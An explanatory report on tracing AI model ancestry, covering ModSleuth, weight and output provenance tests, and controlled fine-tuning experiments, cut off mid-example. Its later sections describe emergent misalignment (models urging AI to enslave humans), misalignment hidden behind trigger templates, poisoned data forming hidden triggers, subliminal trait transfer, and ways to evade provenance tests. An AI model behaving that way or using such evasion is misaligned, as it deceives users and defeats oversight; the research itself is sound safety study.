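Hugging Face's parent tags leave out models that wrote or selected a daughter's training data, although controlled experiments show that a model can pass on traits this way. ModSleuth, a system of AI agents released in June 2026, searches published documents for these ancestors. It produced the figure of 1,060 dependencies for four releases.

ModSleuth starts with the papers, model cards, code and training settings that a developer has published for one release. Its agents find every passage indicating that another model or dataset contributed to the release, and save the evidence for each link. Papers and scripts often use slightly different names for the same model, so ModSleuth merges the matching entries. It then repeats the search for each model or dataset it has found. Finally, a separate AI model reads the evidence, searches the web for corroboration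 and marks each link as verified, refuted or unclear.

The developers of ModSleuth chose four releases with unusually good documentation: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI, Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia, and SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. ModSleuth found 1,654 verified dependencies upstream of the four. The total is 1,060 when each release is counted only with the links found during its own investigation. GPT-5.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose AI systems given the same task, found 314 on this narrower count.

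ModSleuth's lead came mostly from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, which have long and complicated training pipelines. It found 44 dependencies for DR Tulu, while GPT-5.5 Pro found 46. The share that either system missed is unknown because no complete list exists. The researchers tried to make one by hand for a single model and gave up after many hours. Another weakness is that ModSleuth and the verifier both run on Anthropic's Claude, so they could misread a document in the same way.

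Of the 1,654 dependencies, 813 were datasets used in training. Another 350 were operations on training data, in which one model typically generated, rewrote or filtered text for another. Only 28 were links through weights. The remaining 463 were indirect, such as benchmarks the developers used to compare versions.

| Release | Links through weights | Links through operations on training data | Longest chain |
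|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 4 | 96 | 8 steps |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 20 | 266 | 5 steps |
| DR Tulu | 3 | 8 | 2 steps |
| SmolLM3 | 3 | 13 | 3 steps |

(The columns add up to more than 28 and 350 because releases can share a link.)

The count shows that a family tree drawn from parent tags can omit most of the models that shaped a release, even when the tags are complete. It does not show that data matters twelve times as much as weights in the ancestry of a typical daughter. Developers who pretrain their own models, as the makers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 did, have few parents to report and need a great deal of data, while an amateur's quantised copy of Llama has one parent and usually no new training data. The count also treats every link equally, whether a model wrote half the training examples or helped to discard a few bad ones.

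DR Tulu, a model that researches a question and writes a report on it, is a good example. Its main paper attributes the generated training data to OpenAI's models. The appendix mentions a further source, records of how a system called ScholarQA had worked through scientific questions. ScholarQA is another Allen Institute project, and its code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The chain is therefore:

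Claude Sonnet 3.7 → ScholarQA → DR Tulu

DR Tulu contains none of Claude's weights, and an auditor who read only the main paper would not know that Claude was involved. If DR Tulu had a strange habit when citing sources, the auditor might search OpenAI's models for its origin and find nothing. Claude's involvement is inferred partly from ScholarQA's default setting, which is good evidence of the model it used, but whoever produced the records could have changed that setting.

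In a second case, the influence is less direct. SmolLM3's card lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, among its pretraining data. FineMath's makers selected the pages with a classifier, which they trained on ratings of educational value from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, according to the classifier's card. Llama did not write the FineMath pages, but its ratings helped determine which ones were used to train SmolLM3. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbids using the model's output to improve other large language models. It is unclear whether that covers using ratings to train a classifier that filters a dataset, and SmolLM3's card alone gives readers no reason to raise the question.

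Model cards alone would have revealed a minority of these connections. ModSleuth's full graph, which includes relatives outside the direct ancestry of the four releases, has 9,112 links. For 7% of them, the only evidence was in Hugging Face cards, and for 33% there was evidence in more than one kind of document, so cards could support at most 40% of the links. For another 24%, the only evidence was in training code, which most developers of daughter models don't publish.

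Most of the dependencies also come from outside the developer's own organisation, between 75% and 82% for each of the four releases. Olmo 3 has 13 upstream models from its developer, the Allen Institute, and 90 from other organisations, including OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1.

### Missing parents and private daughters

The most obvious gap in the public record is that some fine-tunes have no parent tag, which makes them look like root models in the census. Cebrian found that about 60% of vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, had no recorded parent. He interprets many of these as founders of new families, but he also notes that many vision-language models reuse an existing language model for the text half. Some of the apparent founders may therefore be daughters of well-known language models. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, human annotators recorded derivations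 and other details for the 2,875 models that make up half of all downloads, because Hugging Face's metadata often lacks them. The metadata for less popular models is unlikely to be better.

Undeclared parents make families look smaller and lineages look shorter than they are, so a list of declared daughters is only a minimum. If researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B gave dangerous advice in some situation, they could warn the makers of every model that declares it as an ancestor, but they would miss anyone who had removed the parent tag or never added it. Statistical tests on weights or outputs can identify some undeclared parents.

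A second group of daughters never appears on a public page. A bank can download Qwen, fine-tune it on its own correspondence and run the result on its own servers, and nobody outside the bank will have a record of it. The public download count for Qwen rises by one whether the bank makes one daughter or fifty. Half of the Fortune 500 companies have deployed private models of their own or open models on Hugging Face, as the Chinese journalist 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Open models also handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform for web applications, in June 2026. These figures show that companies use open models on a large scale, but not how many companies altered the weights first.

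The absence of private models from public records matters more than their share of the model count might suggest. A census of public repositories includes a hobbyist's fine-tune with 50 downloads but omits a private customer-service model that answers a million people. Auditors who sample these repositories are therefore likely to see too many experiments and too few commercial products.

Closed models can have daughters too. In a typical fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, and the provider trains a version of its own model on them. The provider keeps the weights on its servers and gives the customer a name for calling the model. Neither the customer nor an outside auditor can compare the daughter's weights with the parent's, and a public model card exists only if one of the two companies chooses to publish one. The provider knows which parent it used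 because it did the training. It could publish the number of daughters of each parent without revealing a customer's data, and it could tell the affected customers when an audit finds a flaw in the parent.

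## Tests that infer a model's parent from its weights or outputs

Hugging Face does not verify the parents that uploaders declare, and a company that sells access to a model may not name one. Researchers have therefore developed provenance tests, which look for statistical signs that one model descends from another. The tests differ mainly in the access they need. Some compare weights, some compare the probabilities that models assign to tokens, and some need only the models' answers.

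### Composer 2 and Pangu Pro MoE

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) named no parent and credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Within hours, a developer who goes by Fynn intercepted the tool's traffic and found an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning.

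Cursor soon confirmed the parent, VentureBeat reported, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a miss. Another executive, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the parent and says the company chose it after comparing several models' coding knowledge and running costs. Outsiders learned of the parent from a leaked name, and would have needed other evidence if Cursor had renamed the model first.

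The evidence in the second case was statistical. On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of making the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the group's members Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 32 standard deviations for each of four kinds of matrix. They put each list on a common scale and correlated it with the corresponding list from another model. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, while most pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also matched several daughters to their documented parents. One was a Qwen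 model that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary network into a mixture of experts, as HonestAGI believed Huawei had done to make Pangu.

This is suggestive, but pairs within the Qwen family reached correlations of up to 0.9, and twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models would reach 0.927. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also reports that the measure partly saturates for models of the same series, because they share an architecture and a training process. However, *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that the measure was 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench, a benchmark for provenance tests.

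Huawei's research lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). HonestAGI had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). The lab replied that it had followed the rules when using other developers' open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The notice is weak evidence about the weights, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model and still train new weights from scratch. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin.

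### Comparing weights

An auditor who has the weights of several models can start by measuring the distances between them. In the earlier loan example, the parent's two weights were 1.00 and −1.00 and the daughter's were 0.97 and −1.00. Suppose someone fine-tunes the daughter to make a granddaughter with weights 0.97 and −0.95. The distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 0.03 from parent to daughter, 0.05 from daughter to granddaughter and about 0.058 from parent to granddaughter. Joining the models by the shortest links gives the correct chain. But the distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which end of the chain came first.

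MoTHer, which Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen published in 2025, adds a second measurement to identify which of two linked models is the parent. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026), MoTHer places the links by weight distance and determines their direction by kurtosis, a measure of how heavily a distribution is weighted towards extreme values. It then searches for the best directed tree. In Ogawa and colleagues' experiments on 25 small families, weight distance alone recovered every link between parent and daughter, but not its direction.

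However, a developer can easily defeat a test that measures the distance between two models' weights. To hide that a model descends from Llama-3.1-8B, the developer could reorder the activations that each layer passes to the next and rearrange all the matrices to match. The model would give exactly the same answers, but its weights would look very far from Llama's.

Zhang and Goldstein's test, MDIR, can detect such a reordering. It starts with the models' embedding matrices, which contain a list of n numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Using the tokens that both models share, it finds the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. It then looks for the reordering of the n positions that agrees best with this rotation, and calls the degree of agreement c. If the rotation is exactly a reordering, or no change at all, c equals n. If the models are unrelated, the rotation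 should be random and c should be small. The p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree this well by chance, is at most about

n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) corrects for searching every possible reordering. For a model with n = 896, c must exceed about 102 for the result to be meaningful.

To see how much retraining the test could withstand, Zhang and Goldstein deleted the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has n = 896, and trained it further with a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the test detected no match. After 3.3 billion, c was 179.6, for a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. A p-value that small rules out a random rotation, but it would be misleading if unrelated models lined up for another reason, such as training on the same text. To check this, they trained four small models from two sets of random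 starting weights on two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched clearly, while those with different starting weights did not, even when trained on the same data.

MDIR made no errors on LeaFBench, but it doesn't show which of two related models came first, or which of several relatives is the parent. It also counts two models as related if all they share is the random weights they started from.

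### TRACE-Edge and token probabilities

Ogawa and colleagues' own method, TRACE-Edge, infers which of two models descends from the other without access to the weights. The auditor supplies a question and its answer, and the model returns the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. Some programs for running models provide these probabilities, but a chatbot that returns only text does not.

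The method assumes that the auditor knows the root model and has a list of tasks that includes every one used for fine-tuning in the family. For each task she collects some question-and-answer pairs, called probes. S is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the tokens of the correct answer, so a value closer to zero means a better fit. The change on a task from model f to model m is

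δ(f → m) = average over the task's probes of (S for m − S for f)

Fine-tuning on a task raises S for that task. If f is the parent of m, δ should be clearly positive for the one task m was fine-tuned on and near zero for the others. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of δ for every task, so δ, unlike a distance, depends on which model is treated as the parent.

In a hypothetical example, R is the root model, A is R fine-tuned on maths, and B is A fine-tuned on translation. The auditor knows that R is the root but not how A and B are related.

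| Model | S on maths | S on translation |
|---|---|---|
| R | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| A | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| B | −1.2 | −1.2 |

On maths, R gives the correct token a probability of about 14% (e⁻²·⁰) on average, and A gives it about 33%. TRACE-Edge scores each possible link as follows:

score = largest δ − max(second-largest δ, |smallest δ|)

The subtraction penalises every relationship except parent to daughter. If f is m's grandparent, m has learned two tasks since, so the second-largest δ is also high. If f is a descendant of m, at least one δ is clearly negative. If f and m are siblings or cousins, each has learned something the other has not, so some δ are positive and others are negative.

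| Possible link | δ on maths | δ on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R → A | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| R → B | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0.2 |
| A → B | −0.1 | +0.7 | 0.6 |
| B → A | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

Three family trees are possible with R as the root. R → A → B has a total score of 1.4, R with two daughters has 1.0, and R → B → A has −0.4. TRACE-Edge chooses the tree with the highest total, which here is the true one. For larger families, it uses a standard algorithm that finds the best tree without listing every possible tree.

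Suppose learning translation had made B forget most of its maths, so that its S on maths was −1.9. The score for A → B would fall to −0.1, and the score for R → B would rise to 0.5. TRACE-Edge would then wrongly label B a daughter of R, because little evidence would remain that B had once learned maths.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 families that they built from two Llama models and one Qwen model. Most families had a root, two daughters and four granddaughters, and each descendant was fine-tuned with LoRA on a task such as summarisation or translation. They ran the test with 100 probes per task, once with probes from the training examples and once with held-out probes, which are similar examples that the models had not seen in training. The table gives the share of models matched to the correct parent.

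| Method | Training examples as probes | Held-out probes |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| Similarity of outputs | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| Naming the root as every model's parent | 0.317 | 0.317 |

Choosing parents at random in a family of seven would score about 0.167. TRACE-Set, a variant from the same paper, estimates which tasks each model's ancestors learned and looks for a parent with one task fewer. TRACE-Set did better than TRACE-Edge when it had the training examples.

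An auditor of someone else's model rarely has those examples, so the held-out results are more relevant to her. In those results, TRACE-Edge beats plain output similarity by only about five percentage points, and its accuracy varies considerably between families. In the families descended from Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 0.233, worse than naming the root every time. The cause resembles the forgetting in the example. With training examples as probes, 22 of 24 measurements of tasks that a model's ancestors had learned showed the expected increase, but with held-out probes fewer than half did. TRACE-Edge apparently detects a model's memory of particular examples more than its skill at a task.

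### Model Provenance Testing and other tests of outputs

If a model returns only answers, the auditor can still check whether it agrees with a suspected parent unusually often. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a hypothesis test. The auditor gives the suspected parent f and the possible daughter g the same short, random prompts and records the token that each considers most likely to come next. She avoids openings such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way. The statistic is the share of prompts on which the two models agree:

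μ = number of matching tokens / number of prompts

Unrelated models also agree on many prompts, so no particular value of μ proves descent. The auditor therefore calculates the same share for control models, which have abilities similar to f's but are not ancestors of g. For each control, the null hypothesis is that f agrees with g no more often than the control does. A z-test for comparing two proportions gives the p-value. The auditor concludes that f is the parent only if she rejects the null hypothesis for every control.

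Making many comparisons raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With ten controls, the auditor sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, up to the largest with 0.05. If any p-value is too high, she stops without a finding.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that f agrees with g on 40% of prompts, the closest control agrees with g on 37%, and the other nine controls on 30% or less. With 1,000 prompts, f's lead over each of the nine distant controls is easily significant, but its lead over the closest control has a p-value of about 0.08, so the test does not identify f as the parent. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, that p-value falls to about 0.009, and the test identifies f as the parent.

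The test only establishes that f resembles g more than the controls do. If g's real parent was missing from the comparison and f merely had similar training data to that parent, enough prompts would make f's resemblance to g significant too. Nikolić and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested over 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. In the larger of their two collections, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall (the share of true parent–daughter pairs that the test found) from 56% to 77%, but reduced precision (the share of its findings that were correct) from 95% to 92%. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90% across both collections.

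These results depend heavily on the controls. Nikolić and colleagues used every pretrained model in each collection, 10 in one and 57 in the other. When they used only four chosen at random, precision dropped to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included many specialised models. A medical model may agree more with any other medical model than with four general ones. The number of prompts is easier to reduce. The researchers got similar accuracy with 500 prompts instead of 3,000 by choosing those on which the known models disagreed most, but the test then lost its formal guarantee.

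PhyloLM (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2025) compares many models at once. It calculates the distance between each pair from how similar their outputs are, then groups the models into a tree using neighbour joining, a method from evolutionary biology. As Ogawa and colleagues point out, this tree has no root, and the known models appear only at the tips of its branches. That suits living species, whose common ancestors are usually extinct, but Llama-3.1-8B and its daughters are all still available. PhyloLM can place these models close together without showing that Llama-3.1-8B is the parent.

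Agreement between outputs is also ambiguous when a company discloses nothing. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, has not named a parent for its model Palmyra X5. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) compared 94 models by their answers to 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a smell". Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Parikh regards this as evidence of similarity but not proof of descent. Writer might have trained its model on Qwen's outputs, for example. The service also charged for 243 tokens of input when he sent a one-line question, so hidden instructions may have influenced the answers.

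Distilled models could make tests disagree for the same reason. A weight test should trace DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to Llama, while a comparison of long answers might well point to its teacher, R1.

### What an auditor gains

Some evidence suggests that an undeclared parent is worth finding. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which attacks designed on a pretrained model worked better against its fine-tuned daughters than attacks designed on unrelated models. They also cite a method for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) that works less well without the parent's weights.

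Provenance testing also takes less work than a safety audit. Nikolić and colleagues' test needs only one output token per prompt, and nobody has to judge whether the token is dangerous. The auditor can reuse the answers from the suspected parent and the control models for every model she checks.

False alarms are a bigger problem when daughters are rare. In Nikolić and colleagues' larger collection, 383 of 531 models were daughters. Suppose an auditor instead screens 1,000 models for descendants of a flawed root, and only 20 are descendants. If her test finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other models, she will get 16 correct findings and 49 false alarms. When the weights are public, she could settle most of these 65 cases with a weight test. Otherwise, she would wrongly accuse about three developers for every one she accused correctly.

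All of this assumes that nobody is trying to evade the test. Nikolić and colleagues explicitly exclude developers who alter a model's outputs to hide its parent. Weight tests are harder to evade with crude changes. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to the embeddings of Llama-3.2-3B. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve, but MDIR still detected the relationship. They acknowledge that some combinations of transformations might evade MDIR.

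Missing models cause another kind of error, because TRACE-Edge has to give every model a parent from those available. If A in the example had never been published, the method would have assigned R as B's parent, and the auditor would not have known that an intermediate model existed. Private daughters make such gaps likely. The auditor also has to know the tasks, which is hard because a developer who hides a model's parent will probably not publish a list of what it was trained on.

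TRACE-Edge also can't handle merged models, because it allows each model only one parent. When there are several suspected parents, Nikolić and colleagues' test picks the one most similar to g and requires it to be significantly more similar than all the others. If g is an equal merge of two of the suspects, neither might meet that requirement, and the test would then miss both parents.

Composer 2 would have been a difficult case for all these methods. Its weights are on servers that outsiders can't inspect, which rules out MoTHer and MDIR. Users reach it through a coding tool that adds its own instructions, so they can't easily compare its next token with Kimi's. It also went through extensive further training and has about a trillion weights, whereas the largest models in Nikolić and colleagues' test had 4 billion.

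Knowing a model's parent for certain still leaves most of an auditor's questions unanswered. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 by training it on a large dataset of mostly code, then on simulated programming sessions that rewarded coding style and communication as well as correct solutions. An auditor could not learn any of this from Kimi's weights. Composer 2.5, the successor, also descends from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor has not disclosed the additional training data, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. An auditor can look up Kimi's known weaknesses, but she has to test Composer 2.5 to find out which of them the training removed and whether it added others.

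## Controlled experiments on how fine-tuning changes behaviour

Outsiders can't trace a change in the behaviour of a model like Composer 2.5 to its cause, so researchers train their own daughters from a known parent, choosing the data and settings. They then compare each daughter with the parent or, better, with a sibling whose training differed in only one respect. If two siblings were trained on the same questions with the same settings, any consistent difference between them must come from the answers in the training data.

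### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that later fine-tuning could weaken these refusals even when the new data contained nothing harmful, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recount in *DataRx*. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a hundred harmless examples can be enough. A developer who fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore make it more dangerous by accident, and a search of the training data for harmful content would find nothing.

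Most of these experiments measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. Another model, the judge, decides whether each answer is harmful. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five chat models on four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each daughter learned one task from 9,000 examples. The average attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests rose from 32.2% to 39.9%.

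| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% |

The three Qwen models account for most of the increase. Llama-3-8B became slightly safer by this measure after training on the yes-or-no questions, with a rate of 34.1%. An auditor who knows only that someone fine-tuned a model on an ordinary task can't be sure whether its refusals got weaker or stronger.

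The same researchers also tested a way to restore refusals. For each parent, they made a weakened copy, trained an adapter to restore the copy's refusals, and added this adapter to that parent's four daughters. The average attack success rate fell to 28.4%, and accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%. One adapter can thus work for several daughters of the same parent, although the researchers had to adjust its strength for each daughter using a few safety examples.

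Part of the variation comes from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and translation, at a low learning rate and at a rate ten times higher. The higher rate weakened safety more in all three models and on most tasks. It also usually produced better task scores, so a developer who keeps the best-scoring version may unknowingly choose the less safe one.

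This contradicts an earlier study, which concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model when they fine-tuned for a specific task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the earlier researchers used low learning rates and parent models with strong refusals. In their own experiments, Mistral-7B became much less safe even at the low rate. Its refusals were weak before fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 65.5% on one test set, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. Both studies could be right about the cases they examined, and either way an auditor would want to know the learning rate.

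Developers often try to preserve refusals by mixing some safety examples into the training data. *DataRx* reports that the result depends heavily on which examples they use. After task training alone, Llama 3's average attack success rate was 20.2%. Adding one safety example for every hundred task examples lowered the rate to 7.5% with random examples from the Aegis dataset, but raised it to 59.2% with random examples from BeaverTails, which the researchers suspect contains many poor ones. A model card could truthfully state that either of the daughter models trained with these added examples had received safety training.

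Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. They trained a copy of a model on harmful answers and called the difference between its weights and the original's the danger direction, V. They then fine-tuned the original on harmless data and measured how far its weights had moved in that direction at each step t:

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / |V|

Here θ₀ is the original weights and θₜ is the weights after t steps. Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 general instructions raised p steadily, although none of the instructions was harmful. While p climbed from 0 to 6, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. After that, p rose more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. If other models behave this way, a second round of fine-tuning could do more harm than a first round of the same size, so makers of granddaughters would need to test for themselves.

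### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a stranger failure than weaker refusals, which auditors already know to test for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained a security flaw and did not mention it, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the models sometimes recommended that AI enslave humans or gave dangerous personal advice, although the training data contained nothing of the sort. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions of its developers and users.

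The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate because the researchers chose those questions without seeing the results.

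Two control groups helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so practice at programming was not responsible. Models trained on similar flawed code that a user had requested for educational purposes did not become misaligned either (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Apparently, models had to learn to give users bad code without telling them in order to become misaligned.

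OpenAI's researchers soon reproduced the effect and extended it beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They again used a model, this time to write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong answers in every subject, but not after training on correct ones. One daughter trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtle errors, which are harder to spot when checking the data by eye, had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

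Evidence from human-written data is less clear. The OpenAI team found broad misalignment from such data only when the daughter had become slightly incoherent or the parent was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers produced more misalignment than training on the most popular answers to the same questions, but the popular answers also produced some. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore warns that harmless training data is not always a clean control.

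#### Which daughters become misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then repeated the training with a different random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They tested the daughters on 240 unfinished sentences. For example, the secure-code daughter of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code daughter described an armed threat.

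Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest families tested, became significantly more misaligned than their siblings fine-tuned on secure code with both seeds. In Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was twice as large with one seed as with the other, and only the larger effect was statistically significant. Two daughter models with identical documentation can therefore differ in how badly they behave.

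Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the effect appears consistently only above about 200 billion weights. This threshold depends on the test and the training. The original experiment found one of its strongest effects in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights (Fortune, 2025). When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 scored as misaligned. But their test includes questions about human safety, so some of these models may just have been repeating what they had learned.

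The length of training also affects whether misalignment appears. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment was detectable. In five of the seven cases in which misalignment appeared, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Stopping early never worked for the medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found that misalignment usually grew as a model fitted its narrow training data more closely.

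#### Why narrow training might spread

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including villains, and later training teaches it to speak as a helpful assistant. Code that secretly harms the user is more typical of a villain, so fine-tuning on such code makes villainous answers more likely on every subject. The OpenAI team found a feature in GPT-4o that they interpreted as a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned daughters behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models, with misalignment rates of up to 62%, and traces the features to web texts about villains and domination.

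A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, proposes instead that fine-tuning breaks the restraints that developers added after pretraining. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models that initially behaved best tended to deteriorate most. But fine-tuning on secure code should then break the restraints too. The OpenAI team also found about as much misalignment when they used the same wrong answers to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and so had less restraint to lose.

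In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had models answer a morality questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code produced over half of the increase seen with insecure code, so much of this damage seems to come from fine-tuning on code in general.

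#### Misalignment that standard tests miss

The OpenAI team reported that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can leave misalignment in place for prompts that resemble the original training data. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when told to write its answers inside a programming template, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. A similar template still brought out misalignment after training on insecure code was followed by training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" control data from the original study also became misaligned when a prompt mentioned education.

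A simpler experiment used recipes to fine-tune GPT-4o. The harmful ones, 20% of the total, were all for fish. The resulting daughter model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, each asked 100 times. An auditor who treated these as 800 independent trials would use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 0.4%. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. Srivastava's theorem describes this problem, where the test almost never includes the condition that causes the failure.

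An auditor who knows what the training data was about can write test prompts on the same subjects and in the same format, but she can't assess each batch of data separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that, in small models, examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden trigger once a developer adds clean ones.

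### Subliminal learning

A person reading Betley's training data could notice that the code was flawed, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to love cats. They then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "cat" more often than it had before fine-tuning.

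The original experiments found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on open models with 10,000 number lists per dataset. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the share of Qwen's answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under its default system prompt. In *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Hughes (2026) reported that harmful traits can pass between models in a similar way.

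#### Why the starting model matters

Transfer of this kind largely depends on the teacher and student having the same starting model. Engels and Nanda (2026) include this condition when they describe subliminal learning in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* A toy example shows why a shared starting model could matter. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its fondness for cats is a, and its preference for high digits is a + b. Raising a to 0.2 produces a teacher that likes cats and also prefers higher digits.

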